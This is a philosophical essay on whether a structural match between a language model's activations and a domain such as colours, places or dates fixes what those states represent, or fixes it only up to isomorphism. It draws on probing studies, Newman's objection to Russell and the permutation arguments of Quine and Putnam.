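# Whether structural fit determines what a neural network represents only up to isomorphism

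## Structures, vehicles and targets

A structural representation stands for something partly by sharing its pattern of relations. On a street map, for example, the marks for two shops are close together when the shops are close together in town, so a person can use the map to plan a route and then walk it. Philosophers have used this idea to explain how brain states can be about the world. Researchers have since found that relations among the internal states of artificial neural networks match relations among colours, places or dates. It is less clear whether such a match is enough to make a state about colours rather than something else with the same pattern of relations.

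### Activations, probes and interventions

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible token (a word or piece of a word) is to come next in a text. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the usual design, the transformer. A transformer assigns each token a list of numbers, then passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts every token's list using the tokens around it. The numbers at a given layer are called activations. In the smallest version of Llama-2, which Meta released in 2023, each list has 4,096 entries.

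Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, three fix a point in a room, and 4,096 fix a point in a space that nobody can picture. Distance and direction still have exact definitions in that space, so we can ask whether the point for "violet" is nearer to "purple" than to "olive", or whether some straight line through it runs from early dates to late ones.

A probe is a simple model, often no more than a weighted sum of the activations, that a researcher trains to read off a chosen property. For example, the researcher might train it on the activations for thousands of city names, paired with the cities' latitudes, and then test it on cities left out of the training. Success shows that the information is there and easy to extract, but not that the network relies on it, which is why Millière and Buckner call decoding on its own merely correlational. To test whether the network relies on the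 information, researchers intervene on the activations and observe the output. When Lasri and colleagues erased information about singular and plural from a model's activations in 2022, the model got worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. Such results are causal evidence about what a state does inside the network, but what the state refers to is a separate question.

### Structures and the maps between them

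A structure is a set of things together with specified relations among them. Take the four seasons with the relation "is followed by", which leads from spring to summer, autumn, winter and back to spring. Now suppose that a network has four internal states, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, whose points sit on a ring in activation space, and take the relation "comes next round the ring" in one chosen direction. Let *f* send *a* to spring, *b* to summer, *c* to autumn and *d* to winter. Then for any two states *x* and *y*:

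*y* comes next after *x* on the ring if and only if *f*(*x*) is followed by *f*(*y*).

The map is an isomorphism because it pairs states with seasons one to one, leaves nothing out and preserves the relation in both directions.

If the network has a fifth state, *a\**, that stands in exactly the same relations as *a* and also maps to spring, the map still preserves the relation, but it is only a homomorphism because two states now share a season. (Textbooks often define a homomorphism as preserving relations in one direction only, from the first structure to the second.) The extra state does not make the network represent the seasons any less. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, defined structural representation by a form of isomorphism and has since conceded that homomorphism serves better, because isomorphism rules out redundancy.

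An automorphism is an isomorphism of a structure with itself. Shifting every season forward by one is an automorphism of the ring of seasons because it preserves the relation "is followed by". The ring has four automorphisms, including the one that moves nothing, so there are four equally good isomorphisms from the states to the seasons. If the relation is instead "comes earlier in a year that begins with spring", winter has to come last, and the only automorphism is the one that moves nothing. Mathematicians call a structure like that rigid.

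In real networks, the match is usually partial, with some states lacking a counterpart in the domain and some parts of the domain lacking a state. It is also approximate, because researchers usually compare distances rather than yes-or-no relations like "is followed by", and report how well one pattern of distances tracks another. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, call complete isomorphism between colour words and colours "rather unlikely", since people use colour words for much besides naming shades.

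The philosophical arguments mostly assume an exact match. This assumption doesn't unfairly favour them, because accepting approximate fit can never reduce the number of things that fit. And once fit comes in degrees, the domain a researcher has in mind may not be the one that fits best.

### Three questions about an internal state

The vehicle is the state that does the representing. Egan's *How to think about mental content* describes it as a physical state or structure that has causal powers and is responsible for behaviour. The target is the thing in the world that the representation is about. The content is what the representation attributes to the target, and it determines when the representation is accurate.

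Suppose an office has a floor plan showing six rooms. We can ask whether the sheet represents anything or is only a pattern of lines, which floor it represents, and how it depicts that floor, namely as having six rooms. If the third floor has seven rooms and the fourth has six, the same sheet is wrong as a plan of the third floor but right as a plan of the fourth. We therefore have to know which floor is the target before we can call the plan mistaken.

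In *Representations, targets, and attitudes*, Cummins (1996) built a theory of representation around errors of this sort. On that view, a representation's content does not depend on how it is used, but its target depends on the purpose for which a system applies it. Cummins held that error makes sense only if content and target can differ. Many other writers use "content" for both. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers who study networks use "feature" in a similar way, sometimes for a direction in activation space and sometimes for a thing in the world, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

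### Why structure appeals

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, groups together the accounts of Swoyer, Cummins, and O'Brien and Opie, which hold that at least some representations count as representations partly because a map carries relations among vehicles onto relations in the world. Artiga (2026) lists many defenders of this view and quotes Gualtiero Piccinini's 2018 remark about an "emerging consensus" in its favour.

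The relations on the two sides can differ in kind. Williams's example is the rat hippocampus, a brain region with cells that each fire when the animal is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to have strong excitatory connections, so the strength of a connection corresponds to how close the places are. In a language model, distance between activations might correspond to a difference in hue or a gap in years.

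Structural accounts of representation appeal to people who study language models partly for philosophical reasons. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns the statistics of the messages well enough to send plausible replies, though it has never encountered the things they mention, such as coconuts. If only causal contact with coconuts could make a state be about coconuts, a model trained purely on text would seem to be in the octopus's position. Matching a pattern of relations requires no such contact, and text might carry the pattern. Structural accounts also have a practical appeal, because the standard tools measure relations among vectors. Mallory adds that a transformer's attention layers routinely compute relations between vectors, so later processing can use the information in those relations.

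Williams warns that a theory resting on structural correspondences alone would count any structure as a representation, with hopelessly indeterminate content, because such correspondences are so common. For this reason, defenders of such theories generally require that the system also use the correspondence.

### Colours

The colour example comes from a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues of three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They mapped the colours in CIELAB, a system of three coordinates (lightness, red to green, blue to yellow) in which distance tracks how different two colours look to people. In an existing survey of American English, 51 people had each named 330 colour chips. The researchers kept the 18 most common colour words and placed each at the average position of the chips people had given that name. They also put the words into template sentences about ordinary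 objects and recorded the models' activations.

They then made two tables of similarities among the 18 words, one from the activations and one from CIELAB, and compared how the pairs ranked in each. The score, Kendall's τ, is 1 when the two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. With the template sentences, BERT's best layer scored 0.24 and ELECTRA's 0.23. Shuffling the colour positions left no significant correlation. The results looked much stronger with a linear map from activations to CIELAB coordinates. The share of variance it explained was up to 0.76 higher for BERT, and up to 0.78 higher for ELECTRA, than on shuffled colours.

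The match is real but modest, and little of it is specific to large models. FastText, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector based on the words that appear near it, scored 0.23 and 0.72 on the same two tests.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a behavioural experiment on colour by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick. They gave a GPT model sixty examples pairing colour codes with names and asked it to name new colours. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. They then permuted the pairs systematically, so that the new assignment was isomorphic to the true one, and the model scored 36%. It could pick up the arrangement from the examples about equally well whether or not the names were correct.

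The best recent successor gives less support to a match with perception. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, tested six newer models on colour descriptions in up to ten languages. The match with CIELAB mostly scored between 0 and 0.2 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. For the everyday and figurative descriptions, it peaked in the early layers and had dropped by about 80% at the last layer. Descriptions containing a basic colour term, such as "bright red", peaked three to four times as high as descriptions like "dull teal". The match between languages was much better, at 0.15 to 0.7.

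Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models share a geometry of colour language, not of colour perception. Some of the agreement between languages may reflect something shallower than a shared geometry, since it is highest at the first layer, where Loyola and colleagues attribute it partly to shared word fragments. Their result still makes the worry about best fit concrete, because the pattern of colour talk is also a candidate target and may fit better than the colours do.

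### Places and dates

The second example is Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They assembled six sets of names, each name paired with a known location or date. They ran each name through Llama-2, saved the activations at its last token, and trained linear probes on them to predict latitude and longitude or a date. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

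| Names | Count | What the probe predicts | R², 7-billion-parameter model | R², 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | Coordinates | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | Coordinates | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Coordinates | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.788 | 0.885 |
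| News headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 |

More flexible, nonlinear probes did little better. If a model only had a separate marker for each country, a probe could still learn from its training labels where every country lies and draw a decent world map, but the geography would then be in the probe, not the model. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark held out whole countries from the probe's training data. They measured a place's error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was, so random guessing would give 0.5. Holding out countries raised the largest model's error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe tended to put a held-out country in roughly the right direction but the wrong position, which they took as weak evidence that the model itself contains some spatial arrangement.

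They also fixed the activation of a single neuron at different values, which changed the decade that the smallest model gave for a famous song, film and book.

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, has since taken this much further with the same model and data. Release dates lie along a curve that bends through several dimensions of activation space. For 1,400 works, Modell added the vector for a target year to the activations, one layer at a time. This made the model more likely to answer with a year close to the target. The effect was strongest around layers 8 and 14 and had vanished by layer 20. These results are good evidence that, for dates, the model's answers depend on the arrangement a probe can find.

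What is being arranged remains open to dispute. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reran the probes on fixed word vectors, which don't process the name beyond averaging, and got R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Fixed vectors for individual Wikipedia articles reached about 0.8 on both. Llama-2 outperformed the word vectors mostly by putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Within a country, its predicted latitudes correlated with the true ones at only 0.35.

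That does not reduce the model to word association. Its typical error on places was 758 km, against 2,448 km for the article vectors, even though each article vector was already matched to the right place. But the result does show how much geography a probe can recover from word use alone. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers a reason: how often two place names or two dates occur together in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in space or time. Text statistics therefore share much of the world's structure, and a model that matches one will tend to match the other.

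### The question

Suppose the match were perfect, so that the points for a set of place names stood in exactly the same relations as the places. Anything else with that structure would match the points equally well, a difficulty that Williams traces back at least to a 1928 paper by Max Newman. Does the match still make the places the target, or does it settle the target only up to isomorphism, narrowing it to a class of domains that share a structure? If it only narrows the target, some further fact must determine which of those domains is the target, if anything does. The candidates are the causal history of the states, how later processing uses them, the naturalness of the properties involved, and agreement among separately trained networks.

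## How permuting the objects preserves the fit

Newman's 1928 paper was about physics. It responded to Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), which argued that we know our own perceptions directly but have to infer everything else, and that we can infer only the structure of the outside world. For example, we can suppose that the physical causes of musical notes form a series, as the notes do, without knowing what property of the causes puts them in that order. Newman replied that if structure were all we knew about the world, we would know little more than how many things it contains. W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam later used much the same construction to argue about what words refer to, and it also applies to the internal states of a neural network.

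### Newman's objection to Russell

Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, counted two systems as having the same structure when they are isomorphic. For example, we can draw a dot for each person in a random collection of people and join two dots with a line whenever those two people know each other. The drawing has the same structure as the group, even though dots and lines are nothing like people and acquaintance.

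On Newman's reading, Russell held that we can know only that there is some relation under which the world has a certain structure. Suppose the structure is the pattern of acquaintance among ten people. We can pair any ten spoons with these people, in any order, and define a relation *R* that holds between two spoons exactly when their partners know each other. The spoons then have the same structure as the people, and we know this without examining them. So from the claim that some such relation exists, we learn only that there are enough objects. Votsis (2003), in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, gives a formal proof that also covers larger collections. From twenty spoons, for example, we can choose ten that have the structure under a suitable relation.

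Newman anticipated the objection that *R* is only a list of pairs, not a real relation. He called a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the things it does hold between. His example was four objects named *a*, *α*, *β* and *γ*, with a relation that links *a* to each of the others. If the relation is defined only by listing those pairs, it is fictitious. But "denoted by letters of different alphabets" links exactly the same objects, and it is a real relation, though a trivial one. Newman thought a real relation could be found in a similar way for any number of objects and any structure. Russell's defender would then have to separate important relations from trivial ones, and Newman saw no basis for doing so when all we know about the relations is which things they link.

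Newman avoided the problem by dropping the claim that we know only structure. If we directly understand at least one relation, such as one event being causally next to another, then it is a real question what structure the world has under that relation. For Newman, we learn something important only from statements about "a given, definite, relation".

Votsis reports that Russell soon wrote to Newman and admitted the mistake. Landini (2018), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, disputes how much he admitted, arguing that a crucial "not" is missing from the published letter. Votsis also thinks that Newman's charge of triviality goes too far. If I count a heap of 133 objects and a heap of 123 and get 256, I have learned something about those objects, even though arithmetic alone gives the same sum. Likewise, discovering a structure by observation can be informative even if set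 theory guarantees that some relation has it. This seems right, but it doesn't pick out a unique relation, and Votsis calls the idea that we can do so a myth.

### Redefining the relations

The spoon example replaced one set of objects with another, but the construction also works within a single set. Suppose four stations, *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*, lie along a railway line in that order. Let *N* be the relation "is next to", which holds between *A* and *B*, *B* and *C*, and *C* and *D*.

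1. Choose a one-to-one map *h* from the stations to the stations. Let it send *A* to *B*, *B* to *D*, *C* to *A* and *D* to *C*.
2. Define a new relation, *N′*, as the *h*-image of the old one: *h*(*x*) and *h*(*y*) stand in *N′* if and only if *x* and *y* stand in *N*.
3. Work through the three pairs. *N′* holds between *B* and *D*, *D* and *A*, and *A* and *C*.

The new relation puts the stations in the row *B*, *D*, *A*, *C*. The map *h* is an isomorphism from the stations under *N* to the stations under *N′*, because step 2 defined *N′* to make it one. The same procedure applies to triples for a relation among three things, such as "is between".

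We can reinterpret sentences about the line without changing their wording. The name "*A*" now refers to *h*(*A*), which is station *B*, the other names change in the same way, and "is next to" now stands for *N′*. The sentence "*A* is next to *B*" was true, and it now means that station *B* stands in *N′* to station *D*, which is also true. "*A* is next to *C*" was false, and it now means that station *B* stands in *N′* to station *A*, which is also false.

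To see why this works for every sentence, start with the simplest ones and build up:

- A sentence that applies a relation to named objects keeps its truth value because of how we defined the new relation.
- A sentence that identifies two objects keeps its truth value because a one-to-one map never merges two things or splits one.
- "Not", "and" and "or" depend only on the truth values of the parts, which haven't changed.
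- "Every" and "some" still work because *h* reaches every station, so running through all the stations *h*(*x*) covers the same ground as running through all the stations *x*.

For instance, "Every station is next to some station" is true on both readings. Button (2013), in *The Limits of Realism*, calls the general result the Permutation Theorem. Except in trivial cases, if a theory has one model (an interpretation that makes all its sentences true), shuffling the objects yields many more with the same structure. Button stresses that the argument needs only elementary considerations, although more advanced theorems often appear in discussions of it.

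There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 one-to-one maps from the four stations to themselves. Two of them, the automorphisms, preserve *N*. One leaves every station in place, and the other reverses the row by exchanging *A* with *D* and *B* with *C*. Each of the 24 maps puts the stations in a different order, but an order and its reverse give every station the same neighbours. So 12 distinct relations on the stations have the structure of *N*, including *N* itself.

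For *n* objects, the number of distinct relations that share a structure is

*n*! / |Aut|,

where *n*! is the number of one-to-one maps from the objects to themselves and |Aut| is the number of automorphisms. Two maps *h* and *k* produce the same relation exactly when applying *h* and then undoing *k* amounts to an automorphism. The maps therefore fall into batches of size |Aut|, with one batch for each relation. The formula gives different answers for different patterns on four objects:

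| Pattern | Automorphisms | Distinct relations with that structure |
|---|---|---|
| A row, with "is immediately to the left of" | 1 | 24 |
| A row, with "is next to" | 2 | 12 |
| The ring of seasons, with "is followed by" | 4 | 6 |
| Newman's *a*, linked to each of the other three | 6 | 4 |
| A ring of people who each know their two neighbours | 8 | 3 |

The less symmetrical a structure is, the more relations on the same objects share it. In a structure with no symmetry, each object has a distinctive place, so every rearrangement of the objects produces a new relation with the same structure. Abdou and colleagues compared the arrangement of 18 colour words with human colour vision. If no rearrangement of the 18 colours preserves all the distances between them, there are 18!, or about 6.4 quadrillion, ways to assign distances to the same colours that have exactly the same structure.

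### What words refer to

According to Button, permutation arguments go back at least to Gottlob Frege in 1893. Quine turned them into a general claim about language. In 1964 he introduced the proxy function, a one-to-one map that assigns each object a stand-in. He required the map to be explicit, so that whenever we can specify an object we can also specify its proxy. In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine reinterprets each predicate as true of the proxies of the things it was originally true of (quoted in Reynolds 1994, *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*).

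One of Quine's examples replaces a dog with the region of space and time that the dog fills over its life. "Fido is a dog" then means that Fido's region is the region of a dog. A more extreme proxy is an object's cosmic complement, the whole world minus that object. Different objects have different complements, so the map from objects to complements is one-to-one. *Ontological relativity II* (2019), a course handout on Quine, works through the sentence "Harry is tall". "Harry" now refers to everything except Harry, and "is tall" applies to the complements of tall things. If Harry is tall, the world minus Harry is one of those complements, so the sentence is still true.

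Quine also held that a speaker would accept or reject each sentence on the same observations as before. No evidence about the speaker's use of whole sentences could then favour dogs over regions. Greimann (2021), in *Ontological Indifference of Theories and Semantic Primacy of Sentences*, quotes Quine's 1981 conclusion: "Structure is what matters to a theory, and not the choice of its objects." Quine did not think this should trouble anyone in ordinary conversation. He wrote, in a passage reproduced in the handout *Things and theories* (2019), that "rabbit" denotes rabbits as long as we stay within our own language. Reference becomes inscrutable only when we translate another speaker's words or consider a permutation of our own.

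Reynolds argues that permuting the objects changes which evidence supports a sentence. Let *f* send London to Mount Everest, Everest to the Moon, the Moon to London, and everything else to itself. On the new interpretation, "London is foggy" means that Everest is the proxy of a foggy thing. If I received convincing evidence that Everest had never existed, while London still looked foggy, I would still accept "London is foggy" but would reject the supposedly equivalent claim about Everest. Quine also hoped to show that a theory could do without dogs and use only regions, but Greimann objects that a region is the region of a dog only if there is a dog to fill it.

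These are good objections to what Quine wanted to do with proxy functions, but they don't undermine the structural match. London and Everest both exist, as do dogs and the regions they fill, and the maps between them preserve structure whatever anyone believes about them. To argue that a pattern fits more than one target, we only need to show that it fits the second, not that the second could replace the first in our theories.

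The London example matches truth values only in the world as it is, so we might hope to rule out the new interpretation by asking what would be true if things were different. Putnam closed off this reply in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He defined two new words, "cat\*" and "mat\*", whose application depends on the circumstances:

| Circumstances | "Cat\*" applies to | "Mat\*" applies to | "A cat\* is on a mat\*" |
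|---|---|---|---|
| Some cat is on a mat, and some cherry is on a tree | Cherries | Trees | True |
| Some cat is on a mat, but no cherry is on a tree | Cats | Mats | True |
| No cat is on a mat | Cherries | Quarks | False, since no cherry is on a quark |

"A cat\* is on a mat\*" is therefore true in exactly the same possible circumstances as "A cat is on a mat". But in the actual world, where some cats are on mats and some cherries are on trees, "cat\*" applies to cherries and "mat\*" to trees. Interpreting "cat" as "cat\*" and "mat" as "mat\*" therefore changes what the words refer to without changing the sentence's truth conditions.

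Only the two nouns change in this example, but in his general proof Putnam permutes the objects in each possible world and adjusts every predicate to match. Reynolds explains how to repair the London example in a similar way, by applying the exchange of London, Everest and the Moon in every world that contains all three and leaving everything in place in the others. The old and new readings then agree in all possible worlds. Reynolds's objection about evidence still applies, because a person who stopped believing in Everest would also stop believing that the two readings must agree.

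In a separate argument, which Button traces to *Realism and Reason* (1977), Putnam claimed that a theory that is ideal by every test we could apply cannot be false. An ideal theory is at least consistent, and a theorem of logic guarantees that any consistent theory is true on some interpretation. Putnam asked what could stop that interpretation from being the correct one. We can set this argument aside because we start with a network whose states already match some domain, and ask whether they match others equally well.

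### The argument for a network

Internal states can take the place of words in all of this. Johnson (2002), in *Structural Semantics*, defended a theory on which a mental state represents an external system whenever a homomorphism maps the one to the other. Such maps always lead to more than one system, which Johnson called the uniqueness problem, and Johnson treated Quine's arguments as a version of it. For a trained network, the argument runs as follows:

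1. The vehicles *V*, with the relations among them, match a target *T* through a structure-preserving map *f*.
2. There is a structure-preserving map *h* from *T* to an eligible target *T′* that sends at least one thing in *T* to something else. *T′* may be *T* itself.
3. If *f* and *h* each preserve structure, so does the composite map, which applies *f* first and then *h*.
4. Nothing besides structural fit settles what the vehicles stand for.
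5. Therefore, nothing makes *f* rather than the composite the correct way to match vehicles with things in the world.

Suppose a network has four states, *p*, *q*, *r* and *s*, in a row in activation space, and *f* sends them to stations *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*. Applying *f* and then the *h* from the railway example sends them to *B*, *D*, *A* and *C*. States *p* and *q* are neighbours, and their new stations, *B* and *D*, stand in *N′*. The same holds for every other pair, because two states are neighbours exactly when their stations under *f* stand in *N*, and those stations stand in *N* exactly when their images under *h* stand in *N′*. This proves the third premise by mathematics alone.

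The first premise is an idealisation, as the evidence on colours and places showed, but the argument doesn't need a perfect match. If researchers compare distances, we can define the new distance between *h*(*x*) and *h*(*y*) as the old distance between *x* and *y*. Every score that depends only on these distances then stays the same. If we permute the 18 colours and move the distances with them, the score of 0.24 that Abdou and colleagues found for BERT does not change.

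This is consistent with the control experiment by Abdou and colleagues, in which shuffling the colours' positions left no significant correlation, because they reassigned the colours but kept measuring with the original distances. The control is strong evidence that the match with those distances wasn't luck. But it doesn't show whether the network's states are about those distances or the rearranged ones, because it didn't include a test of the states against the rearranged ones.

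People who propose a tie-breaker reject the fourth premise because they hold that causal history, use or something else also helps settle the target. Putnam objected that proposals of this kind were just more theory to reinterpret. The second premise can be true for three different reasons.

### Three kinds of alternative

A relabelled alternative, such as the stations under *N′*, depends on a very permissive assumption about which relations are eligible. Set theory guarantees that *N′* exists as a set of pairs, but not that a network could represent such a relation, or even that matching the states to it gives them a different content. If any set of pairs is eligible, the second premise is true of every target with at least two members, and we can produce quadrillions of alternatives without learning anything about the network.

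Now suppose we fix the target's relations in advance, for example as "is next to on this railway line" or as distance across the surface of the Earth. The permissive assumption then no longer holds. We can still send *A* to *B* and *B* to *D*, but *B* and *D* are not next to each other on the line, and we can no longer switch to a relation under which they are. Of the 24 ways to match the four states with the four stations, 22 now fail. Newman's own remedy was to start from a definite relation in this way.

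Gurnee and Tegmark's probing result is not trivial, because they chose latitude and longitude before they looked for a fit, and their probes could have failed to recover them. However, this choice fixed the quantities only for their measurement. It leaves open whether anything fixes latitude and longitude as what the network's states represent, and a defender of structural representation has to explain what does.

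Only two of the 24 matchings meet the restriction, the original and the one that reverses the row. The reversed matching is a symmetry alternative. It keeps the same stations and the same relation "is next to", and changes only which state goes with which station, so *p* now stands for *D* rather than *A*. Here the second premise depends on the target having an automorphism that moves something. We can remove the alternative by adding a relation that the reversal does not preserve. If the line runs inland from the coast, and the states also match the relation "is nearer the coast than", only the original matching is left. A rigid target has no symmetry alternatives, even though it has the largest possible number of relabelled ones.

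Other domains can also fit when we fix the relations in advance. The four lowest floors of an office block form a row under "is directly above or below", and so do the days from Monday to Thursday under "is the day before or after". We don't have to construct these relations from the stations. These separate-domain alternatives make the second premise true only if the world happens to contain a second domain with the right structure under the relations we fixed.

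An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* (2025) shows the difference between relabelling a domain and finding a separate one. It uses three true sentences about sprinters: Bolt is Jamaican, Powell is Jamaican, and Gatlin is not. If "Bolt" refers to Gatlin, "Powell" to Bolt and "Gatlin" to Powell, and "is Jamaican" applies to Gatlin and Bolt, all three sentences remain true, but only because we adjusted the predicate to make them so. They are also true if the names refer to the numbers 3, 5 and 4 respectively and "is Jamaican" means "is odd". In this case, the predicate stands for a familiar property that has nothing to do with sprinters.

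A coincidence like this is easy to find with three sentences, but harder to find as the structure gets richer. We would not expect to find by chance an unrelated domain that reproduces the distances among 39,585 places. But a related domain, the pattern of word use, shares part of the map's structure, since probes can recover some geography from word use alone. This pattern is at least a rough alternative from a separate domain, and a language model encounters it in training. Ruling out odd or artificial relations would not exclude it.

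## Whether isomorphic alternatives are real rivals

The alternative targets that fit a network's states might be the same thing described in different ways, in which case they can't conflict, just as 0 °C can't conflict with 32 °F. Or they might be different things, like two floors of a building. Then it matters which one the states are about, since a floor plan can be right about the fourth floor and wrong about the third.

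### The accuracy test

An assignment pairs each vehicle with a thing in the world, and each relation among vehicles with a relation among those things. Two assignments are real rivals if the representation would be accurate on one and inaccurate on the other in some possible situation, because they then give it different contents. Otherwise, they differ only in what the parts of the representation refer to.

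In *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, Hacohen and Vishne distinguish contents by whether they make a neuron's firing correct or mistaken. Suppose a neuron fires when an animal sees a green dot moving left. The firing is a mistake if the neuron represents "red", but correct if it represents "red or moving left".

In the earlier example of the four railway stations, *p* and *q* are neighbouring states in activation space, and we can treat their being neighbours as a claim about the things they stand for. The table compares four readings of that claim across three orders the stations could have had along the line.

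| Reading of "*p* and *q* are neighbours" | *A*, *B*, *C*, *D* (the actual order) | *A*, *C*, *D*, *B* | *C*, *A*, *B*, *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: *A* is next to *B* | Accurate | Inaccurate | Accurate |
| Relabelled, with a relation that follows the line: *B* and *D* stand in for two stations that are next to each other | Accurate | Inaccurate | Accurate |
| Relabelled, with a fixed list: *B* and *D* are one of the listed pairs | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
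| Row reversed: *D* is next to *C* | Accurate | Accurate | Inaccurate |

When the new relation follows the line, *B* stands in for *A* and *D* stands in for *B*, so the claim is accurate exactly when *A* is next to *B*. This reading and the original are therefore accurate under the same arrangements of the stations. Putnam's "cat\*" and "mat\*" work in the same way, and the result holds for every claim the states could express, as long as we relabel all the objects and relations together.

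A fixed list of pairs, which is one of Newman's fictitious relations, gives a different result. *B* and *D* are on the list however the stations lie, so the claim can never be inaccurate, whereas the original claim can. The list is therefore a real rival, but a poor one, because a claim that is accurate whatever the line is like gives no information about the line.

Reversing the row changes claims about particular stations but not the map as a whole. If we read the complete arrangement as a single claim, that these three pairs are neighbours and no others are, then the reversed assignment picks out the same pairs and is accurate in the same situations. The difference appears only when the network represents something about one member of the domain. Suppose one of the four states on the ring of seasons becomes active to mark the current season. If we shift the assignment by one place, the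 activity that meant "it is spring" now means "it is summer", and the two cannot both be accurate. We could remove the difference by also shifting what counts as the current season, but that would be relabelling, not using a symmetry.

### Colours and colour words

Isomorphic alternatives are most clearly rivals when they concern separate domains. Suppose a language model's state for "violet" is closer to its state for "purple" than to its state for "olive". If the states are about colours, they represent violet as looking more like purple than like olive. If they are about word use, they represent writers as using "violet" in contexts more like those of "purple" than those of "olive". Both may well be accurate today.

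Suppose violet and olive become the colours of a popular football club, and writers start to mention them together constantly. The shades look the same as before, so a model trained before the change would still be right about colours but wrong about current word use. Conversely, we can imagine human eyesight changing while the existing text stays the same.

Colour language and colour perception don't match perfectly even now. If newer models share a geometry of colour language more than of colour perception, as Loyola and colleagues concluded, their states could be a good representation of how people write about colour but a mediocre one of colour itself. Researchers can't judge how accurate the states are without knowing which of these the states represent.

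### Whether anything is left to be right about

If two assignments are accurate in exactly the same situations, it is less obvious that we need to choose between them. Quine and Davidson thought there was no fact about which one is correct. Nimtz (2005), in *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy*, explains that they added to the argument from proxy functions the premise that only people's use of a language determines reference. Use fits many reference relations equally well, so on this premise nothing determines which one is right.

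Quine called the resulting view ontological relativity. It holds that a word refers to something only relative to a translation into some background language, much as a ship has a speed only relative to something we treat as still. On this view, a researcher who says that state *p* refers to station *A* is translating the network's states into English. Another researcher could translate *p* as "*B*", adjust every other translation to match, and be equally right.

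Davidson agreed that nothing decides between such schemes but denied that reference is therefore relative to a language. He held that choosing a language fixes only "the way we answer questions about reference, not reference itself" (quoted in Pietroski 1994, *A Defense of Derangement*). He preferred to compare reference to measurement. If the numbers 1, 2 and 3 record how much someone values three options, then −17, −2 and 13 do so equally well, because they keep the options in the same order and the two gaps equal. Nobody needs to ask which set of numbers is correct. Davidson therefore treated reference as a device for working out the truth conditions of sentences. *Davidson on reference* (Robert Williams 2012) quotes the claim that its function is "exhausted" by that task.

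The comparison works well for relabelling but does not extend to separate domains. In a sealed tank of gas, pressure and temperature rise together, so a single row of marks could indicate both. They are still different quantities, and a leak would break the connection. Colours and colour words are related in the same way.

Even for relabelling, Davidson needed to assume that a permuted theory fits all the evidence as well as the original. Jackman, in *Radical Interpretation and the Permutation Principle*, replies that a theory of what sentences mean is only part of a larger theory of a speaker's behaviour, and that it is far from obvious that the larger theory still works after the permutation. This is a fair challenge, since explaining what someone does takes more than preserving the truth conditions of sentences.

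Numbers provide the best case for indifference. Mathematicians can define the whole numbers as sets in more than one way. In John von Neumann's version, each number is the set of all smaller numbers. In Ernst Zermelo's, each number after 0 is the set that contains only the number before it. So 0 is a member of 2 for von Neumann but not for Zermelo, yet every statement of arithmetic has the same truth value in both. Paul Benacerraf argued in 1965 that arithmetic depends only on how the numbers in the series relate to one another. Button and Walsh (2016) explain in *Structure and Categoricity* that one possible conclusion is that "27" refers equally to whatever serves as 27 in each version. Stewart Shapiro proposed instead that "27" refers to a place in an abstract structure. But we can construct a version of arithmetic in which "27" refers to any object we like, so Shapiro still has to explain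 why it refers to that place.

Indifference between isomorphic alternatives is harder to accept for cats than for numbers. Button and Walsh point out that our use of "cat" has causal links to cats and not to cherries, which makes it at least plausible that assigning cats to the word is better than assigning cherries. It is much less obvious what could connect "27" with one particular object. Structuralism about numbers is therefore weak support for indifference about colours or places, since people can see colours and visit places.

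Conceptual-role theories of meaning give another reason to be indifferent between isomorphic alternatives. In these theories, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) apply the idea to AI in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. Their main example is "postage stamp". A stamp could be made of clear glass or be larger than a house, and perhaps intelligent ants could use a pheromone as one. They argue that we can't understand the word by knowing its referents, because we have never considered most of these possibilities, and that we understand it through its connections with payment, letters and delivery. They also note that we can think about an "aphid-sized accordion", which doesn't exist. They conclude that a language model can have much of what matters for meaning if its internal states are related in the right way, and that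 reference is one optional aspect of a concept's role.

This is a good reply to the claim that a model trained on text has no meanings at all, but it does less to settle what the model's states are about. Piantadosi and Hill also write that having the right relationships allows a thinker to determine the reference, and the permutation argument is an argument against that claim. If the relationships hold only among internal states, every relabelled assignment preserves them. An assignment to a separate domain with the same structure also preserves them, so internal role cannot fix accuracy. Piantadosi and Hill could include links to perception and action in a concept's role, but then those links would determine what the concept refers to.

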